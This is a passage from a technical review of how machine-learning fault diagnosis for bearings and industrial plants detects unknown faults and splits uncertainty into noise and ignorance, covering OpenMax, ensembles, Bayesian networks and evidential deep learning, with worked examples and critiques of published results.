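5. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits.

The earlier window had logits of 1.0 for healthy, 2.0 for an inner-race fault, 4.0 for an outer-race fault and 0.5 for a ball fault. This example adjusts only the top logit. If q is 0.98, the outer-race logit falls to 0.07 and the unknown class gets a logit of 3.93, which gives it a probability of 0.80. If q is 0.36, the diagnosis is still an outer-race fault, but its probability falls from 0.82 to 0.45.

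Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, but it can change the OpenMax output because OpenMax multiplies logits. If 10 is added to every logit and the class averages shift too, the distances, and therefore q, stay the same. But with q = 0.36, OpenMax now reduces the outer-race logit from 14 to 9, below the inner-race logit of 12, so the diagnosis changes to an inner-race fault. Using q directly as the rejection score avoids this.

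Rare faults are a problem here too. If an engineer fits the curve to the 20 largest distances in each class, those are the top 1% of 2,000 healthy windows but two thirds of 30 ball-fault windows, which is too large a share to represent the tail. Xu and colleagues also object that OpenMax needs many examples of every class.

*The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) traces the idea from OpenMax to a fault-diagnosis framework by Yu and colleagues. Li and colleagues extended it to plants with several operating modes. If healthy windows lie near −5 on some feature in one mode and near +5 in another, with a spread of 0.5 in each, their mean is 0. No healthy window lies there, yet an unknown fault at 0 would be at zero distance from the mean. Li and colleagues therefore divide each condition into as many clusters as there are modes. Each cluster has its own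 mean, covariance matrix and Weibull fit, and training pulls the features towards the cluster centres.

### Results on process and machine data

Li and colleagues compared their method with several scores on two simulated plants and the temperature-control rig. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) adds a logit for the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data. The table gives average accuracy, which counts both correct diagnoses of known conditions and rejections of the new fault.

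| Score | Tennessee Eastman plant (18 tests) | Simulated reactor (6 tests) | Test rig (2 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 82.9% | 57.7% | 22.8% |
| Maximum logit | 72.6% | 52.7% | 22.9% |
| OpenMax | 73.2% | 70.7% | 47.8% |
| ViM | 73.9% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.0% | 98.2% | 99.7% |

A classifier that never rejected the new fault would score about 57% on the Tennessee Eastman plant, 44% on the reactor and probably 23% on the rig. Softmax is therefore useful on the Tennessee Eastman plant, somewhat useful on the reactor and apparently not useful on the rig. Maximum logit was not much better than softmax on any of the three. This may be because logits differ in size between operating modes, so a threshold low enough to accept every mode also accepts many unknown faults.

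Much of the advantage of Li and colleagues' method comes from its clusters. With one cluster per condition, average accuracy on the Tennessee Eastman plant fell to 89.9%, and accuracy in the worst test was 56.5%, no better than accepting every input. The method needs the number of operating modes, which may be impossible to specify for a plant whose speed and load vary continuously.

OpenMax also works less well when operating conditions change between training and use. On a laboratory gearbox, *Cross-Domain Open Set Fault Diagnosis Based on Weighted Domain Adaptation* reports an average accuracy of 82.5% for OpenMax and 96.0% for a method that also adapts the features to the new conditions. Two adaptation methods that cannot reject inputs as unknown got about 65%, close to the share of test windows from known classes.

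### When the training data come from one narrow domain

Feature distances can only reflect differences that the features preserve. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue that training on a single narrow domain removes many of these differences. Images from one microscope share a style that doesn't help distinguish the classes, so representing it doesn't reduce the cross-entropy loss. The features then shrink towards the few directions that separate the classes. On one set of tissue images with six training classes, a network with 2,048 features effectively used about five dimensions.

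The experiments used eight narrow image collections, with about a third of the classes held out in most of them. The table gives the average AUROC for the held-out classes and for unrelated images, such as house numbers shown to a tissue classifier. The columns marked "teacher" are for a fix that changes only the training.

| Score | Held-out classes | Held-out classes, teacher | Foreign images | Foreign images, teacher |
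|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.0% | 76.6% | 81.0% | 84.3% |
| Energy | 72.9% | 77.0% | 81.7% | 85.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 72.2% | 72.9% | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.4% | 77.6% | 91.2% | 95.6% |

Feature distances were clearly better than softmax for foreign images, but the choice of score made almost no difference for held-out classes. With held-out classes, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images also rejected 70 to 74% of the familiar ones. An unknown bearing fault is more like a held-out class than a foreign image, because vibration data from one rig is just as narrow, although the experiments used only images.

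In principle, Mahalanobis distance recovers weak signals because it divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction. If known windows have a variance of 0.0001 in some direction, a deviation of 0.05 adds 25 to the squared distance. But when fault examples are scarce, an engineer has to add a small constant to every variance to make the covariance matrix invertible. With a constant of 0.01, the same deviation adds only about 0.25, so the constant suppresses the signal that would reveal an unknown fault. Yang, Kar and colleagues found that unfamiliar images nearly always varied more than familiar ones outside the main class directions, so this signal is usually weak rather than absent.

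Their fix uses a teacher, a large network pretrained on varied images. During training, the classifier also learns to predict the part of the teacher's features that doesn't separate the classes, which forces it to keep that information. The teacher isn't needed after training. Its features are not enough on their own, because their AUROC was 99.6% on foreign images but only 62.3% on held-out classes. A vibration version would need a network pretrained on many machines.

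Researchers disagree about whether to make the known classes more compact. *Don't Collapse Your Features* concludes that centre loss, which pulls each class towards its mean, harms the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found the opposite for their own compactness term, which raised average accuracy on the Tennessee Eastman plant from 92.9% to 98.0%. Their term pulls windows towards several centres per condition, which may preserve more of each condition's structure. Testing on held-out faults with and without the term would show whether it helps for a particular machine.

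### Checking a diagnosis against the bearing's geometry

All the scores so far compare a window with what the network learned in training. Chen and colleagues add a comparison with the fault frequency, which is calculated from the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed rather than learned. For the Paderborn bearings at 1,500 rpm, this frequency is 76.3 Hz for an outer-race fault and 123.7 Hz for an inner-race fault.

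One method gives the network a second output that predicts the fault frequency from the same features as the diagnosis. For healthy windows, the target is the shaft's rotation frequency. To stop the network from memorising one frequency per class, the method stretches or compresses about half the training windows in time by a random factor and changes the target to match. The second output had no measurable effect on accuracy with any of the four network types tested.

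The score is the difference between the predicted frequency and the theoretical frequency of the diagnosed fault. If the network diagnoses an outer-race fault but predicts 120 Hz, the score is 44 Hz, and the prediction fits an inner-race fault much better. Calculating the score requires the bearing's geometry and speed, but not the true fault. The speed has to be accurate, because a 5% error shifts the theoretical inner-race frequency by 6 Hz.

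The average prediction error was about 6 Hz on both datasets, which is surprisingly small for windows that contain only about one impact. An ordinary spectrum of a Paderborn window has a resolution of only 62.5 Hz. Chen and colleagues presume that the network infers the frequency from the shape of the signal, such as how quickly a resonance dies away, rather than from the interval between impacts. The predicted frequency therefore depends on the network, unlike the theoretical one.

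The deviation alone detects wrong fault diagnoses less well than softmax confidence does. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct diagnoses that are also flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the errors.

| Score | AUROC, Paderborn | AUROC, Jiangnan | Correct flagged, Paderborn | Correct flagged, Jiangnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.983 | 0.969 | 6.1% | 14.9% |
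| Frequency deviation | 0.970 | 0.871 | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Both combined | 0.984 | 0.971 | 6.9% | 8.6% |

A weaker score can still be useful if it fails on different windows from softmax. Suppose softmax catches nine out of ten errors. A second score that catches the same nine adds nothing, but one that catches only four helps if they include the error softmax missed. AUROC evaluates each score separately, so it doesn't show this overlap.

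The errors that matter here are those with high confidence. Chen and colleagues looked at fault diagnoses with a softmax confidence above 0.99 and divided them at a deviation of 10 Hz:

| Dataset | Deviation up to 10 Hz | Deviation above 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Paderborn | 7 errors in 15,960 | 7 errors in 905 |
| Jiangnan | 1 error in 1,382 | 2 errors in 278 |

On the Paderborn data, checking the 905 deviating windows, about 5% of the confident diagnoses, would find half the remaining errors. Checking the same number at random would find fewer than one error on average. The Jiangnan result is much less certain, since chance alone would put at least two of three errors in the deviating group about 7% of the time.

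The comparison leaves out a stricter softmax threshold. Softmax can also rank the windows above 0.99, so a threshold that sent another 905 windows to the inspector might find as many errors. The small rise in AUROC from combining the scores suggests that both detect most of the same errors. The apparently stronger result on the Jiangnan data, a fall from 14.9% to 8.6%, depends on the single hardest window, because catching 95% of only 15 errors means catching all of them.

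The check covers only windows that the network diagnoses as faulty, so in the Paderborn test it did not cover the 182 faulty windows that the network labelled as healthy. For most of the misclassified inner-race faults, the predicted frequency was also wrong. It was close to the shaft frequency, as for a healthy bearing, so extending the check to healthy diagnoses would probably not find these errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that detecting them requires evidence from outside the shared network.

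In longer recordings, an envelope spectrum, which shows how often bursts of vibration repeat, can measure the fault frequency without a neural network. The Paderborn recordings last four seconds, enough for about 305 outer-race impacts and a spectral resolution of 0.25 Hz. A monitor could run this analysis on recordings that the classifier calls healthy and refer any with a clear peak at a fault frequency to a person. Chen and colleagues did not test this combination, nor did they test the frequency check on held-out faults. All the damage in their data was artificial, and a worn bearing in service may produce bursts at less regular intervals.

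## Separating noise from ignorance with repeated predictions

Some wrong diagnoses score well on every measure an engineer can calculate from one network. A second network, trained separately on the same recordings, can expose some of these errors by giving a different diagnosis, since the two cannot both be right. Comparing several predictions for the same window may also show whether the window is noisy or the training data are incomplete, which a single softmax output cannot show.

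Suppose a network gives a window a probability of 0.5 for "healthy" and 0.5 for "inner-race fault". The vibration may be ambiguous, in which case a longer recording might resolve the ambiguity. Or the network may have seen too few inner-race faults, in which case an experienced engineer might recognise this one. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) give a similar example for images in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. If an object is hidden from view, the remedy is to take a new picture, but if the object is unfamiliar to the model, the remedy is to ask a person who may know what it is.

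If a second network also outputs (0.5, 0.5), the window is probably ambiguous. If one network outputs (0.99, 0.01) and another outputs (0.01, 0.99), each is confident in a different diagnosis, and the training data evidently did not determine which is right. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so the program has to keep the separate outputs to distinguish them.

### Splitting the predictive entropy

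Let p_k^(m) be the probability that network m gives class k, and p̄_k the average over all M networks. The predictive entropy of the average, or total entropy, is

H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k ln p̄_k = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_k^(m) ln p̄_k

Writing ln p̄_k as ln p_k^(m) − ln(p_k^(m)/p̄_k) divides this into two terms:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p^(m)) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_k^(m) ln(p_k^(m)/p̄_k)

The expected entropy, on the left of the plus sign, is the average of the networks' entropies and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information, on the right, estimates epistemic uncertainty. It measures how far the networks' outputs lie from their average, and it is zero only if the outputs are all identical. The name comes from information theory, where this quantity is how much learning the true class would reveal, on average, about which network to trust.

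Three pairs of outputs with the same total entropy show the difference:

| Outputs of the two networks | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

*JUCAL* (2026) compares the case in the top row to several doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the case in the bottom row to doctors who are sure but contradict each other.

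Mutual information does not show which classes the networks disagree about. If half of ten networks output 0.9 for an inner-race fault and 0.1 for a ball fault, and the other half output the reverse, it is 0.368. It is also 0.368 if the same disagreement concerns "healthy" and "ball fault", which matters much more to whoever decides whether to stop the machine. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, therefore calculate a separate score for each class:

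C_k = Var(p_k) / (2 p̄_k)

The variance is taken over the predictions, and the class scores sum to approximately the mutual information. In the example, each of the two disputed classes scores 0.178 and the others score zero. Dividing by p̄_k matters for rare faults because a probability that averages 0.01 cannot have a variance above 0.0099, however strongly the networks disagree. With the variance alone, the networks would appear to agree on every rare fault.

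Toure and Stephens tested this on 39,970 photographs of retinas, where missing a serious case is much worse than a false alarm. When they used the scores for the two serious grades, instead of mutual information, to decide which patients to refer to a doctor, their measure of missed serious cases fell by 34.7%.

The split also has a limit, as de Jong and colleagues point out. The total entropy cannot exceed ln K, so the mutual information must shrink as the expected entropy approaches that value. With four classes, the maximum total entropy is 1.39. If heavy noise raises the average entropy of the separate outputs to 1.2, the mutual information is at most 0.19, even for a fault that was absent from every network's training data.

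### Where an unseen fault shows up

This split has no separate term for domain uncertainty. An unseen fault raises the mutual information only if the networks extrapolate differently, as Sahoo and colleagues' two gearbox networks did when they gave conflicting probabilities for an eccentric gear.

Networks with the same training data can also make the same mistake. In the earlier two-feature example, the classifier ignored vibration at the ball-fault frequency because the training bearings had almost none, and every network trained on those bearings might do the same. If they all output (0.95, 0.05) for a severe ball fault, the total entropy is only 0.199 and the mutual information is zero, the same as for a slightly ambiguous healthy window. If they all output (0.5, 0.5), the split attributes all the uncertainty to noise, even though the fault is of an unknown type.

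*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares models on a two-class example. A small ensemble had high expected entropy where the classes overlapped and high mutual information where there was less data, roughly as intended. But another model labelled the uncertainty in a gap inside the data as aleatoric. In a plant, the same error could occur at a shaft speed between two recorded speeds, and an engineer might conclude that the sensor is noisy when the real problem is missing data.

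High mutual information is also ambiguous, because it can result from either a new fault or a known fault with few recordings. Lian and colleagues criticized softmax for not separating these two cases, but mutual information does not separate them either.

### Three ways to obtain different predictions

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network:

1. Train the network with dropout, which sets a random selection of its internal values to zero in each training step.
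2. Leave dropout switched on after training and run each window through the network K times.
3. Average the K softmax outputs and calculate the two parts of the entropy.

*CLEAR* (2025) notes that Monte Carlo dropout makes an ensemble out of a single network after training. Training takes little compute, but how much the outputs disagree depends on the dropout rate. At a rate of zero, all K outputs are identical, so the mutual information is zero for every window. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, therefore doubt the usual Bayesian interpretation of dropout when nobody has tuned the rate on the training data.

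A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution, usually a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. Bayes' rule defines the correct distribution given the training data, but calculating it exactly is infeasible for a large network. Variational inference instead looks for the closest distribution q(w) of a simple form by minimising

loss = −E_q[ln p(D|w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

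where D is the training data and p(w) is a prior distribution chosen beforehand. The left term is the cross-entropy loss averaged over random draws of the weights. The right term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distributions that stray from the prior and so keeps the weights from becoming too certain. More training data gives the left term more influence, which usually narrows the distributions. Each prediction then uses a fresh draw of the weights. In *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Droguett and colleagues, 2021), the Bayesian network has almost twice as many parameters as its ordinary counterpart and makes 100 predictions per window.

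A deep ensemble consists of M networks, each trained from different random initial weights and with the training examples in a different order. It needs M times as much computation to train and M times as much storage as one network. The software library *probly* (2026) uses ten networks in its benchmark. Making the networks more different from each other may help more than adding more of them. On a text classification task, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that five output heads with different settings gave a better epistemic signal than fifteen with identical settings, whose predictions converged.

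It also matters which part of the network varies. In the models that Jalayer and colleagues tested, dropout acts just before the last layer, and only the final dense layers have Bayesian weights. All ten predictions for a window therefore use the same convolutional features. If those features don't distinguish a ball fault from a healthy bearing, repeating the prediction won't recover the difference. An ensemble learns several sets of features, and one of them may preserve that difference.

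### Six bearing conditions, each left out in turn

Jalayer and colleagues compared all three approaches on the Case Western data, leaving each of the six conditions out of training in turn. Each window has 512 samples and lasts 43 milliseconds. Neighbouring windows overlap, and the random split separates some neighbours into training and test data, which probably makes all the models look better than they are.

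The dropout and Bayesian models made ten predictions per window. The uniform ensemble had four networks, each with one convolutional block and two dense layers. The mixed ensemble had two of these networks and two deeper ones that included an LSTM. For every model, the score was the total entropy of the averaged output. The table shows how many windows of the unseen condition each model flagged at the more cautious of two thresholds. Setting this threshold requires only windows from known conditions.

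| Unseen condition | Dropout | Bayesian | Uniform ensemble | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 41.4% | 41.0% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Inner-race fault | 81.4% | 98.0% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Ball fault | 54.9% | 47.0% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Outer-race fault, centred | 80.1% | 65.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Outer-race fault, orthogonal | 81.8% | 74.6% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Outer-race fault, opposite | 88.6% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
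| Average | 71.4% | 70.4% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| Known windows flagged, average | 9.0% | 14.9% | 14.6% | 10.3% |

The test with no healthy training data is unrealistic, because a plant has more healthy recordings than any other kind. Excluding it, the ensembles still lead clearly, averaging 93.4% for the uniform ensemble and 97.6% for the mixed one, compared with 77.4% for dropout and 76.2% for the Bayesian network. They also lead at the less cautious threshold, where the mixed ensemble flagged 89.1% of unseen windows and 1.8% of known ones, compared with 67.4% and 7.0% for dropout. But setting that threshold required examples of the "unknown" condition, which a plant would not have.

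The dropout model missed nearly half of the ball-fault windows, but the ensembles missed at most 7%, so the vibration contains enough information to recognise the fault as unfamiliar.

These results do not show that averaging several networks improved detection. The study has no baseline that uses only one softmax network, and the uniform ensemble's members have a different architecture from the dropout model. One member alone might have detected most of the unseen faults.

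This could happen in practice because the thresholds are so low. For the unseen ball fault, the uniform ensemble's threshold was an entropy of 0.0001. If three of the four networks give a diagnosis a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0.99995, the entropy of the average is 0.00015 and the window is rejected. The ensemble can therefore flag a window on which all four networks give the same diagnosis with near certainty. A single network with an equally strict threshold might do much the same.

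Jalayer and colleagues also recommend ensembles because they predict faster. The ensembles took about 5.5 seconds on the test set, compared with 13.7 for the dropout model and 15.3 for the Bayesian network. Every model took 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per pass over the test set, so the ensembles were faster because they made four passes instead of ten. Jalayer and colleagues chose the smallest number of passes that gave stable results for each model. The ensembles took longer to train, at about eleven minutes each, while the dropout and Bayesian models took about four.

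Prediction time would hardly matter for a single sensor. Even the slowest model took no more than about 11 milliseconds per window, a quarter of the window's length. A dropout model like this one could also compute the features once and repeat only the last layer, so ten predictions would take little longer than one.

### What happened when they added noise

In a second experiment, Jalayer and colleagues trained the models on clean windows from all six conditions and added noise to 20% of the validation and test windows. They used Gaussian, impulse, Rayleigh and Weibull noise. The table averages their results over the four types, again at the cautious threshold.

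| Noise level | Dropout | Bayesian | Uniform ensemble | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (−5 dB) | 74% | 79% | 89% | 94% |
| Medium (0 dB) | 47% | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| Slight (5 dB) | 26% | 25% | 56% | 54% |
| Clean windows flagged | 10% | 10% | 19% | 10% |

Detection falls sharply as the noise gets weaker. With slight Weibull noise, the dropout model flagged 19.9% of the noisy windows and 10.1% of the clean ones, so the score barely separated them. The other threshold did not solve this, since with slight Gaussian noise it flagged 37.8% of the noisy windows but also 26.0% of the clean ones. Even this "slight" noise, at 5 dB, has about a third of the signal's power.

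However, the system should accept a noisy window if its diagnosis is still right. Jalayer and colleagues count every flagged noisy window as a success and do not report how often the diagnoses of noisy windows were wrong. The low detection rates for slight noise could therefore mean either that the models miss dangerous errors or that they diagnose correctly despite the noise.

They describe this as a test of aleatoric uncertainty, but the models were not trained on this kind of noise. Training on noisy windows would have taught the models how the noise affects the signal, so much of the uncertainty is domain uncertainty. A purer test of aleatoric uncertainty would use the same noise in training and testing.

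Both experiments use total entropy, so an operator cannot tell from a high score whether noise or an unseen fault caused it. The models had already produced the separate predictions, so Jalayer and colleagues could have split the entropy into noise and ignorance with almost no extra computation. Their study shows that total entropy from an ensemble can flag unfamiliar bearing windows, but it does not test whether repeated predictions separate noise from ignorance.

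### Fault-diagnosis studies that separate the two parts

Zhou and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2021. They trained a Bayesian network on bearing recordings from the University of Ottawa, with ball faults left out, and compared total entropy with the standard deviation of the 100 predictions, which measures only their disagreement. The unfamiliar inputs were random images, the ball faults, and known windows with four simulated sensor faults. These are the AUROCs for separating them from normal test windows:

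| Unfamiliar input | Total entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Unseen ball fault | 89.5% | 87.7% |
| Sensor offset | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| Sensor drift | 86.2% | 90.8% |
| Wrong sensor scaling | 82.3% | 89.6% |
| Added sensor noise | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Disagreement between repeated predictions was the better signal for three of the sensor faults but slightly worse for the unseen ball fault, the case where epistemic uncertainty is supposed to help. It also detected added noise almost perfectly. A plant that treated disagreement as a sign of a new machine fault would therefore send an engineer to inspect the machine when the problem was in the sensor.

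Zhou and colleagues also show an ordinary softmax network confidently labelling a ball fault "healthy". But they show only one window and give no AUROC for that network, so the gain over softmax is unknown here too.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) calculate the entropy split itself in *Collaborative and trustworthy fault diagnosis for mechanical systems*. They run three Bayesian networks in parallel, each on a differently smoothed version of the vibration signal. On known bearing conditions, the individual networks scored between 97.8% and 98.6% on F1, which combines precision and recall. Directly merging their outputs lowered the score to 94.4%. Choosing the network with the lowest mutual information for each window raised it to 99.7%, so the epistemic part evidently helped identify which network to trust.

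They then gave the bearing classifier recordings of gears as unknown inputs and rejected any window whose mutual information exceeded a threshold. Rejection raised the F1 score from 57.1% to 84.2%, and choosing the network with the lowest mutual information raised it to 93.0%. A second classifier, trained on gears, then diagnosed most of the rejected windows, which reduced the number left for a person from about 1,000 to 103.

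Without rejection, every gear window counts as an error, so almost any sensible score would have improved on 57.1%. Xu, Zhao and colleagues did not test total entropy or softmax confidence as the rejection score, so it is unclear whether the split itself helped. The two parts also did not separate cleanly, because the aleatoric estimate rose on the unknown recordings too. In a further test on a real wind turbine gearbox, they trained the method on two days of data and tested it on the following eight. They describe its performance on unknown damage there as still limited, and attribute this to day-to-day changes in the signals.

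*An uncertainty decomposition-based automated out-of-distribution detection framework* (2025) argues that existing Bayesian methods fail to distinguish types of anomaly. It proposes a finer decomposition of uncertainty and a statistical test that automatically rejects unfamiliar windows.

The most convincing use of the two parts gives each a different job. Mohammadi and colleagues train an ensemble on normal operation to predict what a sensor should read, and compare the prediction with the actual reading. Each network outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The total variance then splits in the same way as the entropy:

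σ² = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)²

The average of the predicted variances represents noise, and the variance of the predicted means represents ignorance. The rule for alarms is:

1. If the variance of the means exceeds a limit, withhold the diagnosis.
2. Otherwise, raise an alarm if the reading differs from μ̄ by more than 2.576σ, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% if the errors are normally distributed.

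Suppose four networks predict temperatures of 69.9, 70.0, 70.0 and 70.1 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A measurement more than 1.3 degrees from the mean prediction triggers an alarm. If the process becomes noisier and each predicted standard deviation rises to 1.0, the limit widens to 2.6 degrees and monitoring continues. If the networks instead predict 60, 68, 73 and 79 degrees, their training data probably did not include such conditions, and the system makes no decision. Adding the noise and the disagreement into one total would make it harder to choose between these two responses.

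### How well the parts separate in practice

This separation depends on expected entropy measuring noise and mutual information measuring ignorance. An early comparison, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022), found that ensembles separated noise from ignorance better than dropout and Bayesian layers. A much larger benchmark later cast doubt on the whole approach.

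*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports that the two estimates, expected entropy and mutual information, ranked ImageNet images in much the same order. Their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that produce a distribution of predictions, including dropout and deep ensembles.

Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge that some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Using disagreement between human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty, they estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between Mahalanobis distance in feature space and the entropy of an ordinary softmax network. An engineer could calculate both scores from a single network.

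Plain softmax also did well in other parts of the benchmark. At separating right from wrong classifications, most methods had an AUROC within 1.4 percentage points of an ordinary network's. The scores that best detected corrupted images often did not measure disagreement. The strongest method that produces several predictions, an ensemble with shared features and separate output layers, fell to the level of an ordinary network when Mucsányi and colleagues replaced its best score with the ones from the entropy split.

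de Jong and colleagues object that correlation is the wrong test. If noisy examples really are the ones with little training data, two accurate estimates have to be correlated. They propose instead to change one kind of uncertainty at a time and check that only the matching estimate responds. In one experiment, they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic part. In the other, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should mainly change the aleatoric part.

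Mutual information passed these tests fairly well. It fell as the training data grew and was relatively stable as label noise increased. Deep ensembles did best, and on ImageNet an ensemble trained from scratch gave an epistemic estimate that met both requirements. Expected entropy did worse, because it rose for every method as the training data grew when it should have stayed constant.

A likely reason is that networks trained on little data fit it almost perfectly and become overconfident, so the entropy of each network's prediction is too low. In a plant with few fault recordings, expected entropy would then understate the noise, and the noise would seem to increase as more recordings were collected.

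The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. de Jong and colleagues are right that correlation alone proves nothing, but 0.78 is well above the 0.45 that Mucsányi and colleagues could explain. Part of the remaining difference may come from pretraining. Mucsányi and colleagues started all their models from a pretrained network, and Toure and Stephens, as well as de Jong and colleagues, found that pretrained models separate the two parts less well than models trained from scratch. Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights probably stay too similar to disagree. This creates a trade-off for fault diagnosis, because pretraining greatly improved the detection of unfamiliar images in Pearce and colleagues' experiments.

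None of these benchmarks used vibration data. The closest was a set of brain recordings, one of four datasets de Jong and colleagues used. Mutual information from a varied ensemble is therefore reasonable to try on a machine, but there is only weak evidence that expected entropy measures sensor noise.

### Comparing an ensemble with one of its members

An engineer who trains an ensemble already has the baseline that Jalayer and colleagues left out:

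1. Leave one fault out of training, as in the earlier test for softmax confidence, and train all the members without it.
2. Save every member's softmax output for the held-out windows and for known test windows.
3. Calculate three AUROCs for separating the two groups, using the entropy of a single member, the total entropy of the average and the mutual information.
4. Calculate the same three for separating right from wrong diagnoses among the known windows.

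If a single network detects a fault as well as the ensemble average does, the other networks add computation but no further protection against that fault. If total entropy detects the fault better than mutual information does, disagreement between the networks is not the part of the score that detects it, and splitting the score doesn't help as an alarm for that fault.

To check whether mutual information and expected entropy separate ignorance from noise, the engineer can retrain the ensemble on a quarter, half and all of the recordings. As de Jong and colleagues did, the engineer can keep the share of each condition the same and train for more epochs on the smaller sets. Removing whole recordings is better than removing single windows, because overlapping windows contain much the same information. As recordings are added, mutual information on a fixed set of test windows should fall and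 expected entropy should stay about the same. If expected entropy rises, a high value of it is not a sound reason to buy a better sensor.

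## Networks that output evidence instead of probabilities

An ensemble needs several trained networks to show whether a window is ambiguous or the training data are incomplete. Evidential deep learning tries to get this information from a single pass through one network. It replaces softmax with an output layer that gives an amount of evidence for each class, and a small total is supposed to indicate incomplete training data. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced the method for images in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, and other researchers have since applied it to bearings.

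### From evidence to uncertainty

A function that never returns a negative number, such as ReLU, turns each raw score of the last layer into the evidence e_k for class k. The rest is arithmetic:

α_k = e_k + 1

S = α_1 + … + α_K

p_k = α_k / S

u = K / S

Here p_k is the probability of class k and u is the uncertainty. Without any evidence, every α_k is 1, so S equals K and u is 1.

The α_k are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is, whereas softmax outputs only one set. When S equals K, all sets are equally plausible. As S grows, the distribution narrows around the mean probabilities p_k.

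With the four classes healthy, inner-race fault, outer-race fault and ball fault, the formulas give:

| Evidence | Class probabilities | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.25 each | 1 |
| (20, 20, 0, 0) | 0.477, 0.477, 0.023, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| (40, 0, 0, 0) | 0.932, 0.023, 0.023, 0.023 | 0.09 |
| (20, 20, 20, 20) | 0.25 each | 0.05 |

The first window shows no sign of any known condition, so somebody should look at the machine. The second shows strong signs of two conditions, so it is ambiguous, and a longer recording might help. Softmax would give the same output for the first and last windows, although the first is unfamiliar and the last resembles every class.

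However, the uncertainty is not independent of the confidence. Every class receives a probability of at least 1/S, so a large uncertainty leaves little room for a confident diagnosis. Hasan, Martuza and Alghamdi (2026), in *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification*, prove that

u ≤ K(1 − c) / (K − 1)

where c is the largest class probability. With four classes and a confidence of 0.95, the uncertainty can't exceed 0.067. If the network misdiagnoses an unseen fault with a confidence of 0.997, the uncertainty is at most 0.004, however unfamiliar the vibration is. The evidence can help explain why a diagnosis is doubtful, but it can't give a high uncertainty to a confident error.

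### How training produces evidence

Training labels give the true condition of each window but not the right amount of evidence, so the loss has to determine that amount. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir derived three losses from the Dirichlet distribution. They chose the one based on squared error because the two logarithmic ones produced excessively strong beliefs and less stable results. For a label y_k that is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, it is

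L = Σ_k (y_k − p_k)² + Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)

The left sum is the error of the mean probabilities and the right sum is the spread of the distribution. With four classes, a window without evidence has a loss of 0.90. If the network assigns 36 units of evidence to the true class and none to the others, the loss falls to 0.011 and the uncertainty to 0.1.

This loss can leave some evidence for wrong classes. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir give the example of a large circle in a handwritten digit, which is good evidence for a zero but also occurs in a six. If the training data contain few sixes, reducing the evidence that the circle contributes may cost more on the zeros than it gains on the sixes. They therefore add a penalty:

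λ · KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The vector α̃ equals α except that the true class's parameter is set to 1, so the penalty depends only on evidence for wrong classes. With four classes and λ = 1, one unit of evidence for a single wrong class adds 0.30 to the loss, and ten units add 3.14. The weight λ starts near zero and reaches 1 after ten passes through the training data, because a full penalty from the start could suppress all the evidence before the network has learned useful features.

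In their experiments, the evidential network was about as accurate as its competitors. On five categories of small photographs it reached 83%, compared with 76% for softmax and 84% for dropout. They also tested digit-trained networks on images of letters, and networks trained on the five photograph categories on five other categories. The evidential network's predictions for these unfamiliar images had much higher entropy than those of softmax, dropout or a deep ensemble. But the published curves cover only the unfamiliar images. A network that was less certain about everything would look equally good, so the curves don't show whether a threshold could separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

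### Prior networks

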